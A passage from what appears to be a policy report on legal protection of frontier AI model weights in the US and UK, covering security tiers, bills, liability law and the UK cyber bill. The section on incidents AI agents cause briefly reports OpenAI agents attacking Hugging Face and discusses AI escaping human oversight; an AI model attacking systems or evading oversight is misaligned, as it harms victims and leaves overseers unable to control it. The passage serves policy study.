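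One standard could combine these parts. Developers above a threshold for compute or research spending would file a confidential questionnaire, as chemical sites did, and the regulator would assign their models to tiers. The regulator could also require a smaller developer to file if intelligence agencies advised it. The standard would specify the attacker that models in each tier must be protected against. The three attackers in the table roughly match those that RAND's security levels 3 to 5 are meant to stop.

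| Tier | Unreleased weights it would cover | Attacker to stop | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Any model above the threshold | Criminal groups, disgruntled employees | Yearly outside audit |
| High | Models that would clearly help a foreign state | Most state hacking operations | Approved plan, surprise inspections |
| Highest | The few whose theft could cause great harm | A top-priority state operation, with government help | Mock thefts by testers with clearances |

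Testers could stage a mock theft without putting the real weights at risk. The developer would store a file of random numbers, the same size as the weights and under the same protection, and testers would try to steal it. This would address much of the complaint about paperwork, because a developer with every policy in order could still fail the test.

The basic tier could start from measures that security specialists already recommend. In *EFF to Lawmakers*, Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly (2026) urge lawmakers to base AI cybersecurity rules on best practices. That advice works less well for the highest tier, because no company has yet shown that it can meet that tier's requirements. The leading developers seem to be only at or just below RAND's level 3, so even the high tier would need a deadline some years away.

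The standard would need a new statute that named a regulator and empowered it to set minimum measures, assign tiers, inspect, issue temporary emergency directives, and stop a developer from using a model until the developer fixed a serious weakness. Fines alone would not be enough, because a company that spends billions on computing could treat a penalty of $25,000 a day, or about $9 million a year, as a cost of business. The statute would also have to require the government to help in the highest tier, since it would be unreasonable to punish a company for failing to stop a foreign intelligence service that the government had told it nothing about.

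Even without a statute, agencies could write security requirements into their contracts with AI developers, as the Pentagon does with its suppliers. But the requirements would bind only the developers that wanted the contracts.

### The voluntary framework of 2024

In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published a framework for AI in critical infrastructure that has almost none of these features. According to Morrison Foerster, it gives voluntary recommendations to five groups: cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners, civil society and the public sector. It advises developers to test for vulnerabilities and to support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure. It advises cloud providers to check their suppliers, test their systems and use encryption.

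The advice is sensible, but it is mostly about how utilities, hospitals and banks can use AI safely. It has no tiers, no specified attacker to defend against, and no inspections or penalties, so a developer that ignored it would face no legal consequence.

The department wrote the framework with an advisory board of technology executives and others, which it had set up in response to the 2023 AI order that Trump later revoked. In January 2025 the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees. Morrison Foerster thought the recommendations might become an industry standard anyway. The framework is not known to have been formally withdrawn, and companies can still follow it, but there is no sign that anyone in government is updating it or checking compliance.

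### Bills in Congress

The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, comes closest to a binding federal standard. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. These requirements would have to address how developers secure unpublished weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. Developers would have to follow their frameworks and pay for a yearly independent audit, and violations could cost up to $1 million each per day.

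The bill sorts developers into two tiers by revenue and AI development spending. A large developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. For a very large developer, the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. A licensed outside organisation would have to assess at least every six months whether a very large developer's safeguards were adequate. The under secretary could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so the government could not extend the rules to a small laboratory with a model worth stealing.

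How well the bill would protect model weights depends on regulations that nobody has written. A strict under secretary could specify a type of attacker and require developers to show that they can stop it. A lenient one could accept a well-written description of whatever a developer already does. The yearly audit would then check only whether the developer had followed its own description.

The reporting rule is stronger. A developer would have 72 hours to report unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or theft, even if nobody was hurt. The same deadline would apply to loss of control of a model. This would close two of the gaps in CIRCIA and the state laws.

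Other proposals would bind developers without setting a standard for protecting weights:

- Senator Mark Warner's bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), would make developers give the NSA their weights at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 a day, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). That would create another copy for spies to look for.
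- The American AI Security Act would require an NSA review before deployment, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The review would examine what a model can do, such as help with cyberattacks.
- The AI Kill Switch Act would make companies keep the ability to shut down their systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

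Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes duties to test models, publish safety plans and submit to outside evaluators, but no minimum level of protection for model weights. Two milder bills would produce information rather than impose duties. One would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop voluntary standards against distillation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. The other would have the Government Accountability Office audit how well developers protect their weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Such an audit would be a good first step, since legislators know very little about these protections beyond what companies choose to disclose.

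None of these bills is law. Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but Trump can veto what they pass. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), compulsory rules on frontier models have bipartisan support, but the scope and timing of any law are uncertain.

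A state will probably impose a binding security duty before the federal government does, as the European Union already has. From January 2027, Illinois will require large developers to adopt safeguards against theft of their model weights, tampering and unauthorised access, according to Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights*. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would bar states from imposing new obligations in areas such as audits and incident reporting. Trahan's outline, released on 19 November, would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

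## Liability protections and duties

People could sue an AI developer for sharing information about an attack, for failing to prevent one, or for harm its AI caused. Federal infrastructure law mostly protects companies that share information. It offers much less protection to a company that fails to prevent an attack, and almost none to one whose AI causes harm.

Congress focused on protecting information sharing because companies are wary of describing an attack if a regulator or a plaintiff's lawyer might learn of it. Three laws reduce that risk, and a fourth, the SAFETY Act, protects sellers of approved security technology. None of the four depends on the President designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector, though CIRCIA's protection for mandatory reports matters only to companies required to report.

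### Information given to Homeland Security

The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects information that a company voluntarily gives the Department of Homeland Security about the security of critical infrastructure. The information must not be customarily public, and the company must include a statement that it expects the act's protection. A developer might rely on the act when reporting a weakness in the system that holds its model weights.

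The department then cannot release the information under the Freedom of Information Act. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. According to the U.S. Code's *Critical Infrastructure Information*, an official who knowingly discloses it without authority faces up to a year in prison and mandatory removal from the job.

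The act protects the submission but not the underlying facts. A plaintiff can still demand the developer's own logs and emails, and prosecutors can use the submission itself. A voluntary submission also does not satisfy any legal duty to report the same incident to a federal agency.

The act's regulations, published in the eCFR, use the statutory definition of critical infrastructure rather than the list of sectors. The act also covers "protected systems", which include software and data that directly or indirectly affect whether a critical facility can operate, so a developer whose model helps run a power plant might already qualify. Designation would help slightly by making it harder for an official to reject a developer's submission.

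### Information shared with other companies

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 applies to any private company, whether or not it belongs to a critical infrastructure sector. It bars lawsuits over monitoring a company's systems for threats and sharing or receiving technical details of threats and defences. Governments cannot use the shared details to take enforcement action against a company's lawful activities, although regulators may use them when writing security rules. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, published by the law firm Wiley Rein in 2026, also lists an antitrust exemption among the act's protections.

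Under the antitrust exemption in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, OpenAI could tell Anthropic which addresses an intruder had used. But the act does not permit rivals to fix prices or exchange "information regarding future competitive planning". An agreement among developers to delay their next models until they had better security would probably fall outside the act's protection.

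The act also creates no duty to respond to a warning. A developer that ignored a warning it received could still face an ordinary negligence claim, because the lawsuit would concern its failure to act, not its receipt of the warning. This is an inference from the act's wording, not a settled rule.

Congress has let the act lapse twice since it was first due to expire on 30 September 2025, once during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026, before President Trump signed a retroactive renewal on 3 February. A stopgap funding law then extended it to 11 December 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) still gave that date on 23 November. The act was therefore in force in early December, but no further renewal was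 known.

The House has passed a defence bill that would extend the act through 2035, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep that provision. In July, the Senate failed to open debate on its own version of the bill. Senator Rand Paul, who wants the act to address free speech concerns, has blocked other attempts at a long-term renewal, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). Industry groups told House leaders that the Gold Eagle clearinghouse depends on the act's protections. If the act lapses again, Congress may renew it retroactively, as it did before, but companies cannot safely assume that it will.

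### Reports under CIRCIA

CIRCIA bars any lawsuit based solely on a company's submission of a required report. Courts and regulators also cannot admit the report, or drafts and messages created only to prepare it, as evidence, and opposing lawyers cannot demand these documents. The limits on evidence and discovery seem to cover voluntary reports as well.

All other material remains open to discovery in a lawsuit. If a developer's engineers write an analysis of a break-in to help repair the damage, a plaintiff can request it, even if the company later copies half of it into its report. Companies will therefore want to keep such analyses separate from the documents they prepare for the report.

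Under the U.S. Code, federal, state and local regulators cannot penalise a company using information that they obtained solely from its report to CISA. This protection does not apply if the regulator expressly lets companies meet its own reporting rules by reporting to CISA, so a company that files one report instead of several might give up some protection. Regulators may also use the reports when writing security rules, so a few reports of stolen weights could lead to binding standards for every developer.

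The same protections cover a company that failed to report but answers CISA's first request for information. If CISA has to issue a subpoena, its director can pass the answers to prosecutors or regulators.

### Approved security technology

Of the four laws, only the SAFETY Act of 2002 limits what a company might have to pay after an attack. Congress passed it to encourage companies to sell anti-terrorism products without fear of ruinous lawsuits. The Secretary of Homeland Security approves particular products and services, regardless of the seller's sector.

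Approval caps the seller's total liability at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. The department cannot require more insurance than is reasonably available on the world market. Plaintiffs must sue in federal court and cannot win punitive damages. A higher level of approval adds a presumption that the seller can use the government contractor defence, which can defeat a claim altogether. Plaintiffs can overcome the presumption only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in the seller's application, according to the U.S. Code's *Support Anti-Terrorism by Fostering Effective Technologies* (2023).

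A frontier model would not normally qualify for SAFETY Act liability protections, because the technology must have a specific anti-terrorism purpose, but the system that guards the model's weights might qualify. Airports and stadiums have won approval, according to Haynes Boone's *Terrorism Liability Protections Available Under the SAFETY Act*, and companies are seeking it for a growing number of cybersecurity products.

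Even then, the protection applies only if the Secretary finds that the attack was an act of terrorism. The attack must have been unlawful, caused harm in the United States, and used methods designed or intended to cause mass destruction, injury or other loss. LexBlog calls this a high bar and notes that the government did not declare the Boston Marathon bombing an act of terrorism under this definition. But Finch (2015) told a House subcommittee that the Secretary has broad discretion over which unlawful acts qualify. National Law Review's *Homeland Cybersecurity Limiting Cyber Liability Through Anti Terrorism Statute* adds that the department reads "harm" to include financial harm, though it noted that the protections were untested in data breach cases.

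Quiet theft of model weights would be hard to call an act of terrorism. The Secretary could perhaps treat it as a method intended to cause "other loss", but a developer would be unwise to rely on that.

### Could designation raise the standard of care?

In a negligence case, a court asks whether a company took reasonable care, given how likely the harm was, how bad it could be, and what prevention would have cost. No American court is known to have applied a stricter standard merely because a company belonged to a critical infrastructure sector. But a plaintiff's lawyer could use designation as evidence, because the government would have announced that the company's failure could seriously harm the country, and might also have warned the company that a particular state was targeting it.

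In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Most tug companies did not supply radios, but the court said that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution. A frontier developer could therefore be held liable even if its security matched its rivals'.

The other line concerns attacks by third parties. In 2003 a federal judge in New York allowed victims on the ground to sue airlines and airport security companies over the September 11 attacks, because the crashes were a foreseeable result of careless screening. The law firm Pillsbury claims, in a fact sheet promoting the SAFETY Act, that numerous courts since 2001 have found terrorist attacks reasonably foreseeable. Theft of model weights is at least as foreseeable, since the companies discuss it in public, and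 a plaintiff would surely quote Anthropic's admission about its own defences.

Designation could also help a developer defend itself. A company that had followed its lead agency's advice and accepted every inspection CISA offered would have good evidence of reasonable care. Binding rules would affect a case more than designation, whether they helped or hurt the developer. In many states, breaking a safety law counts as negligence, or as evidence of it, if the law was meant to protect people like the plaintiff. The Illinois requirement to safeguard model weights may therefore matter more in court than federal designation.

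Shareholders would have a harder case. *The SAFETY Act* (Jones and Tiao, 2019) describes claims that directors failed to protect a company against cyberattack or to disclose the state of its security. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, shareholders who allege poor oversight must show that directors acted in bad faith. In 2022 a Delaware court dismissed such a claim against the directors of SolarWinds over the attack on its software, noting that they had not allowed the company to break any law. By the same reasoning, directors would probably be safe if they neglected a voluntary programme, but might be liable if they knowingly ignored a binding security rule.

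### Penalties for attackers

Federal sentencing guidelines recommend longer sentences for hackers whose offence involved a system used to run critical infrastructure, and a further increase if they substantially disrupted that infrastructure. The guidelines have their own broad definition of critical infrastructure, with examples such as power, water and banking, so a judge could apply these increases to an attack on an AI developer even without a designation. Stealing model weights without causing disruption would bring the smaller increase at most. Longer sentences will not deter foreign intelligence officers who never leave their own country.

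### Stolen weights and a hospital

Suppose the President has designated frontier AI as a critical infrastructure sector. A foreign intelligence service steals a contractor's password, copies a developer's best model, and passes it to a criminal group. The group uses the model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and shuts the hospital down, and a patient dies.

| Who might sue the developer | Ground | Main obstacle |
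|---|---|---|
| The patient's family | Negligence in guarding the weights | Proving a duty to strangers, and that the stolen model caused the death |
| The hospital | Negligence | Many states bar negligence claims for purely financial loss |
| The developer's customers | Breach of contract | No obvious loss unless the thief also took their data |
| Shareholders | Poor oversight or misleading statements | Proving bad faith, or that the company misled investors |
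| A state attorney general | Breach of a state AI security law | Proving that the safeguards fell short of the law |

The family has the most sympathetic claim, but it would struggle to prove causation. The attackers may have used several models, and a skilled hacker might have found the flaw without any of them. The developer would also argue that two sets of criminals and the hospital's weak security came between its own mistake and the death. A product liability claim looks even weaker, because the developer never sold the model to the group and the group may have removed its safeguards.

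The information laws would barely affect these lawsuits. The 2002 act would keep the developer's voluntary briefings to Homeland Security out of the case. CIRCIA would do the same for the developer's incident report, and would stop the attorney general from relying on that report alone. But every plaintiff could still demand the access logs, the contractor's security reviews, and any email in which an engineer had asked for better protection and been refused. The 2015 act would help only if somebody sued the developer for warning its rivals.

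The SAFETY Act could cap the developer's liability, but only if the department had approved the system guarding the weights and then declared the hospital attack an act of terrorism. A court would also have to accept that a system built to prevent the theft was "deployed in defense against" the later attack on the hospital. Each of these conditions is doubtful. The President's designation would block none of the five claims and might help the family show that the developer knew what was at stake. The Solarium Commission's proposed liability protection might have changed this, but Congress never enacted it.

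### Nuclear power's capped liability

Nuclear power has the broadest liability shield of any American infrastructure industry. In the 1950s, private insurers would not cover the cost of a major reactor accident, and manufacturers would not build reactors without liability protection. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has since extended to the end of 2065.

The operator of a large power reactor must buy $500 million of liability insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. Together the two layers provide roughly $16 billion. The industry owes nothing above that, although Congress has undertaken to consider further compensation. The money covers suppliers' liability as well as operators'. In a serious accident, operators give up many of their usual defences,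 so victims generally do not have to prove negligence. The scheme can cover accidents caused by sabotage or theft.

Cristian Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes something similar for frontier AI. Developers would be liable for catastrophes without proof of fault, up to a limit, and would have to carry insurance. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor their clients and lobby for stricter rules. The family in the hospital case could then claim without proving that the developer was careless. Mandatory insurance would also address the risk that a developer goes bankrupt before paying its victims. If developers shared an insurance pool, each would have a reason to care about its rivals' security, since it would have to help pay for their failures.

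A cap also weakens developers' incentive to prevent the worst outcomes, because they do not bear the full cost. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the nuclear cap was worth about $600,000 a year per reactor, a modest subsidy, but nobody has comparable accident data for AI. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil instead proposes increasing liability. He wants courts to award punitive damages for smaller harms that could easily have become catastrophes, because no developer could pay for the catastrophe itself.

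Nuclear operators also accept licensing, resident inspectors and mock attacks, none of which frontier developers face. Giving developers the liability cap without those duties would serve the public poorly. Treasury Secretary Bessent has opposed liability exemptions for AI companies. A pool would also be harder to fund, because the nuclear scheme spreads its cost over more than 90 reactors, whereas five AI developers would each have to pledge over $3 billion to match it. Investigators can usually trace radiation to a plant, but an attack on a hospital may leave no sign of which model the attackers used or whether they had stolen it.

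## The United Kingdom's regime and its reach to AI developers

British officials can treat a system as critical national infrastructure (CNI) based on how much harm its loss or compromise would do. They don't need to pass a law or name a whole industry. Legal duties come separately, mostly from the Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018. Frontier AI is not one of the UK's CNI sectors, but data centres became one in September 2024. A bill nearing the end of its passage through Parliament in December 2026 would put security duties on data centres and on some suppliers of technology to essential services.

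### The definition and the unpublished list

The official definition covers assets, facilities, systems, networks and processes, and the essential workers who run them. According to *Sector Security and Resilience Plans* (2016), their "loss or compromise" must be able to cause a major detrimental impact on the availability, integrity or delivery of essential services, or a significant impact on "national security, national defence, or the functioning of the state".

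This wording fits the theft of model weights better than the American phrase "incapacity or destruction". An intruder who copies a model's weights has compromised the system that held them, even if no customer notices, and harm to national security counts without any interruption of service. Tampering also fits, because the definition mentions integrity. A secret training method might qualify as a process. But the wording only helps a developer whose systems officials already regard as infrastructure, and officials look for infrastructure sector by sector.

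*Cyber Security for Critical National Infrastructure*, a guide by the consultancy Arcanum, lists 14 sectors: energy, water, transport, communications, health, emergency services, defence, government, finance, food, chemicals, civil nuclear, space and data centres. The list has no information technology sector, which is where a frontier developer most naturally belongs in the United States. Each British sector has at least one lead government department. The Cabinet Office's *Public Summary of Sector Security and Resilience Plans 2018* (2019) describes the yearly plans in which these departments assessed the main risks to their sectors and set out how they would address them.

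CPNI's *Critical National Infrastructure* says that belonging to a sector does not make a company's systems critical. The lead department decides which systems in its sector qualify, using a method described in NCSC's *Criticalities and CNI Knowledge Base Industry Flyer*. The department first maps its sector's essential functions, then the systems that provide them and the organisations that run those systems. It then estimates what would happen inside and outside the sector if a system were compromised. Officials record the results in a database shared within government.

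The method could reveal dependence on AI that a list of AI companies would miss. If hospitals came to rely on one model to read scans, the health department should find that model when it traces how hospitals read them. It is less likely to find an unreleased model, since no essential function depends on it yet.

The government does not publish the list of individual systems, and the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), which advises on protecting them, is not subject to freedom of information law. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any AI developer's systems are on the list.

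### Data centres since September 2024

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced on 12 September 2024 that data centres would become a critical national infrastructure sector, the first addition since space and defence in 2015. He promised a team of senior officials to watch for threats, priority access to the security agencies, and help coordinating emergency services during an incident. He also hoped the status would reassure investors that Britain was a safe place to build.

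The announcement put no security duties on data centre operators, and Parliament was still working on such duties two years later. Operators did gain a lead department and a promise of attention. Most of the official team's work is confidential, so there is no public evidence on whether its warnings have prevented an attack or whether priority access has sped up anyone's response.

A developer that rents space in a designated data centre benefits slightly and indirectly. If officials warn the operator about a planned break-in, or get a fire crew to the building sooner, the tenant's machines are safer. But most thefts of model weights would go through the tenant's own accounts, code and staff, which the operator does not protect. The designation does not give the tenant its own contact in government, and the operator may be unable to pass on what it learns in classified briefings.

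CNI status may soon have a direct legal consequence. On 3 December 2026 the government announced that it would ban CNI providers and public bodies from paying ransomware demands. The Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* says the measures will go into a National Security Bill, with more detail in an action plan later that month. Help Net Security's *UK to ban ransomware payments for public sector, critical infrastructure orgs* (2026) reports, citing the BBC, that the ban will also cover demands based only on stolen data and that organisations that break it will face fines.

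If a frontier developer were a CNI provider, the ban on ransom payments would prevent it from paying a criminal to keep its weights off the internet. Paying would offer little protection anyway, since the thief could keep a copy. The ban might deter criminals who want money, though some participants in a 2025 workshop at the think tank RUSI doubted this because most ransomware gangs do not choose British victims deliberately. It would not deter a foreign intelligence service. The government will also have to explain how the ban applies to those on its unpublished list of critical companies.

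### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The UK government introduced the *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) in the House of Commons on 12 November 2025. It amends the 2018 regulations, which already cover services such as water, energy, transport and health care. Kennedys' *The bill reshaping the cyber security landscape (UK)* lists the additions as data centres, managed service providers, designated critical suppliers, and companies that control large electrical loads.

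The Bill is not yet law. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which replaced the department that wrote the Bill, proposed 64 amendments, according to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*. The table gives the main categories as they stood when the Bill was introduced, so some details may have changed.

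| Category | Who is covered | Regulator | A frontier developer's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | Sites with an IT load of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if the owner uses the site only for itself | Ofcom, jointly with the sponsoring minister | Covered only if it operates the site |
| Digital services | Online marketplaces, search engines and cloud computing, except small firms | Information Commissioner | Arguably covered when it rents out a model online |
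| Managed service providers | Medium and large firms that manage customers' IT and have access to their systems | Information Commissioner | Covered if it runs customers' systems for them |
| Critical suppliers | Companies that a regulator designates one by one | The regulator of the service they supply | Covered if essential services depend on it heavily enough |

Any large AI data centre would exceed the size threshold many times over. The operator must manage risks to the systems it relies on to provide the data centre service. These are the building's own networks and controls, not the servers a tenant brings in.

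Managed service providers are firms that look after a customer's computers on a continuing basis, for example by monitoring them or installing updates. Selling software does not by itself put a company in this category. A developer that only answers requests sent to its model probably falls outside it, but one whose AI agents had standing access to a company's network and administered it under contract might well qualify.

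Regulated companies would have to send a first notification within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a full report within 72 hours. Both would go to the regulator and to the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the cyber defence arm of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Data centres, digital services and managed service providers would also have to tell the customers whom the incident had probably harmed. Companies would have to report significant security breaches even when service continued, as Business Quarter notes. This matters for theft, which may not interrupt service. According to *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026), the government widened the test again in September by adding to the data that companies must consider.

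The most serious breaches would carry fines of up to £17 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was greater. Lesser breaches would carry fines of up to £10 million or 2 per cent. Google's parent company had revenue of roughly $350 billion in 2024, so if a regulator counted the whole corporate group, its maximum fine would be about $14 billion, far larger than the daily penalties under the American chemical and pipeline rules.

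*Updating the UK's cyber security regulations*, a guide from the aerospace and defence trade body ADS, expects the Bill to come into force in phases, with many measures needing further regulations first. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) expects little practical effect until about 2028. That date is a compliance site's estimate, but it is plausible given how much ministers have left to later rules.

Ministers would also gain the power to extend the regime to new activities by regulation, which they could use to cover frontier developers without another act of Parliament. But the activity must be essential to the economy or to the day-to-day functioning of society, so the power would not clearly cover a developer whose model matters only because a foreign state wants it.

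### Incidents that AI agents cause

CISA's proposed reporting rule would probably not have required OpenAI to report its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. British ministers have since tried to deal with this kind of incident through the Bill.

On 12 October the government said it would consider how companies could identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) also promised work on loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human oversight. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told IT Pro in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the statement contained no new power, timetable or obligation on developers. She warned that any reporting duty might apply only to the victims of an incident, meaning the operators of essential services.

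A week later the government proposed an amendment that partly answered her. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, and that consultation and further regulations will follow.

Opinions differ on how much the clause would do. Smith (2026) wrote in October, in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, that it would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Miller, whose company monitors AI agents, thought it too weak in his November commentary, *Cyber security*. He describes a power to gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an agent. He adds that when the MP Chi Onwurah asked the minister for an example in the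 Commons, the minister had none ready and suggested that he might need to reply by letter.

The two readings are compatible, because a power can reach companies worldwide and still apply only after a narrow set of events. If agents like OpenAI's broke into a British water company, ministers could presumably demand an explanation from the developer as well as the victim, which American law would not clearly allow. But the clause would not cover a foreign spy's theft of a model's weights, because copying them does not cause a loss of control over an AI agent. Miller says companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all.

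### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London and develops Google's Gemini models. Of the leading frontier developers, it is the one a British regulator could most naturally treat as domestic, but the Bill fits its parent company better.

Comms Council UK (2026), a telecoms trade body, lists search engines and cloud computing among the digital services in the Bill. Google provides both. If Google sells a Gemini model through its cloud service, the systems that run the model are arguably part of that service, and Google would have to protect them. The research systems that DeepMind uses to train its next model are not part of any service that British customers use. The regime could therefore cover an older model but not the unreleased one, which is probably the one a foreign state most wants.

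A theft of model weights from the running service might be reportable even without an outage. Google could argue that it bore the loss and that the effect on British users was too small to be significant. The regulator could answer that a breach deep enough to expose the weights had also exposed customers. The final regulations may settle whether such a theft is reportable, but the Bill was written to protect people who rely on a service, and the theft of weights matters mostly to others.

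Officials could identify DeepMind's systems as critical in their own records without the Bill, because the CNI definition covers harm to national security. They would still have to decide which sector and lead department DeepMind came under, since a model developer is not a data centre or obviously part of communications.

### A US laboratory's London office

OpenAI and Anthropic both have offices in London. Suppose a researcher at one of these offices has access to unreleased weights stored in the United States, and a foreign intelligence service steals her password and uses it to copy the weights.

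The office is not a data centre, and the Bill does not regulate a company merely for employing researchers. The company might count as a cloud provider if it sells its models to British customers, wherever its headquarters are. Even then, it would probably have no duty to report the theft in Britain, because the stolen model was not part of the service those customers were using. The American parent would probably have to report the theft to CISA once the CIRCIA rule was in force.

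A British regulator can reach a company headquartered abroad. Burges Salmon's *Ten AI Giants, One Regulator And A Lesson For Everyone Else* (2026) reports that ten developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, made or promised changes after the Information Commissioner's Office examined how they handled personal data. But data protection law covers only personal data. It would clearly apply to a theft of model weights only if the thief also took such data, because whether the weights themselves contain any is disputed.

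The London staff could be an easier target for espionage than their colleagues in San Francisco. They may have the same access, but American security clearances generally go only to American citizens. Officials in the two countries would have to share what they knew about a spy, and both governments would have to be willing to tell the company.

### A model supplied to a hospital or an energy company

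On 3 June 2024 criminals attacked Synnovis, a company that tests blood for hospitals in south-east London. The hospitals' own systems still worked, but without test results the hospitals had to postpone thousands of appointments and operations. Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records that the minister Ian Murray opened the Commons debate on the Bill in January 2026 by describing the events of that day.

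The power to designate critical suppliers is meant for companies like Synnovis. A regulator may designate a company that directly supplies the provider of an essential, digital or managed service and relies on computer systems to do so. An incident at the company must be able to disrupt the service, and the disruption must be likely to have a significant impact on the economy or daily life. Small firms can qualify. The regulator must consult the company before deciding.

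Suppose a hospital trust uses a frontier model to decide which scans a doctor should read first. If doctors can go back to reading scans in order of arrival, a day without the model would cause delays, and designation would be hard to justify. If the trust has cut its staff because the model does half the work, the developer looks more like Synnovis. For an energy company, a model that drafts customer letters would not qualify, but one that helps balance supply and demand on the grid might.

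Many trusts will buy scanning software from a vendor that rents the model, not from the developer. The vendor is then the direct supplier, and the health regulator cannot bypass it to designate the developer. There may be another route to designation if the vendor counts as a digital or managed service provider, because it then has its own regulator. That regulator could designate the developer as a supplier to the vendor, but somebody would first have to discover that the vendor used the model.

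Later regulations will largely determine what a designated supplier must do. An evidence submission to Parliament includes the complaint that suppliers would be designated without matching baseline duties. Those duties will probably concern the reliability and security of the service to the hospital. A developer could meet them with good backups and a second data centre, which would add another copy of the weights.

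The government has also sought powers over what essential services buy. *UK gov floats new essential services measures* (Woollacott, 2026) reported in August that these might include a ban on buying from risky vendors. Lord Holmes, quoted by Mondaq, said the amendments could let ministers require companies to get Cabinet Office clearance for technology contracts before signing them. This protects customers from their suppliers, and might keep an untrusted foreign model out of a British power company, but it does not help a trustworthy supplier guard against theft.

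### Help from the protective security bodies

The NCSC advises on computer systems. NPSA, part of the domestic intelligence service MI5, advises on buildings, staff and how foreign states approach people. Their combined advice covers most of the ways to steal model weights.

A developer can already use much of this help. The NCSC's Early Warning service, which alerts organisations to signs of an attack on their networks, is free to any organisation in the UK. NPSA publishes guidance on insiders, and the two bodies jointly advise technology start-ups on protecting their ideas from foreign states. A small laboratory that has never considered espionage could learn a lot from that advice, but a large developer would want a named official who will tell it which of its suppliers or employees a foreign state is trying to use.

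That kind of help depends more on official priorities than on legal status. CNI designation would strengthen a company's claim to it, as Kyle's promise to data centres suggests, but MI5 can also warn companies that are not designated. Officials would be unlikely to ignore a known plot against DeepMind just because it belonged to no CNI sector. But demand on their time is growing. IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined.

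British law also protects developers' secrets without any designation. Under the National Security Act 2023, a person who obtains a trade secret for a foreign power can go to prison for up to 14 years. This gives police a reason to investigate an employee who copies weights for a foreign state.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) evaluates frontier models, including some American ones before their release, and studies what they could do in a cyberattack. It does not guard the companies' networks. Its staff understand these systems better than most officials do, and could help the NCSC judge which weights would be most dangerous if stolen. AISI's access to models is voluntary. Lord Tarassenko sought amendments in the House of Lords connected with giving it statutory powers.

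### The missing frontier AI bill

A law written for developers could deal directly with unreleased weights, but the government's AI update of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, citing the severe risk that AI poses to human rights. Such a bill might or might not also cover the separate issue of protecting developers from espionage.

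Ministers have not ruled out legislation. Howse reported in September that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks, and in October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". But the government has resisted a single regulator for cyber security. Mondaq reports that it rejected Lord Birt's proposal for an Office for Cyber Resilience, which could have recommended new sectors for regulation.

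At the end of November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for an international agreement under which developers would report incidents quickly and independent experts could check how they manage risks. He plans to pursue it during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

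## European Union law and general-purpose AI providers

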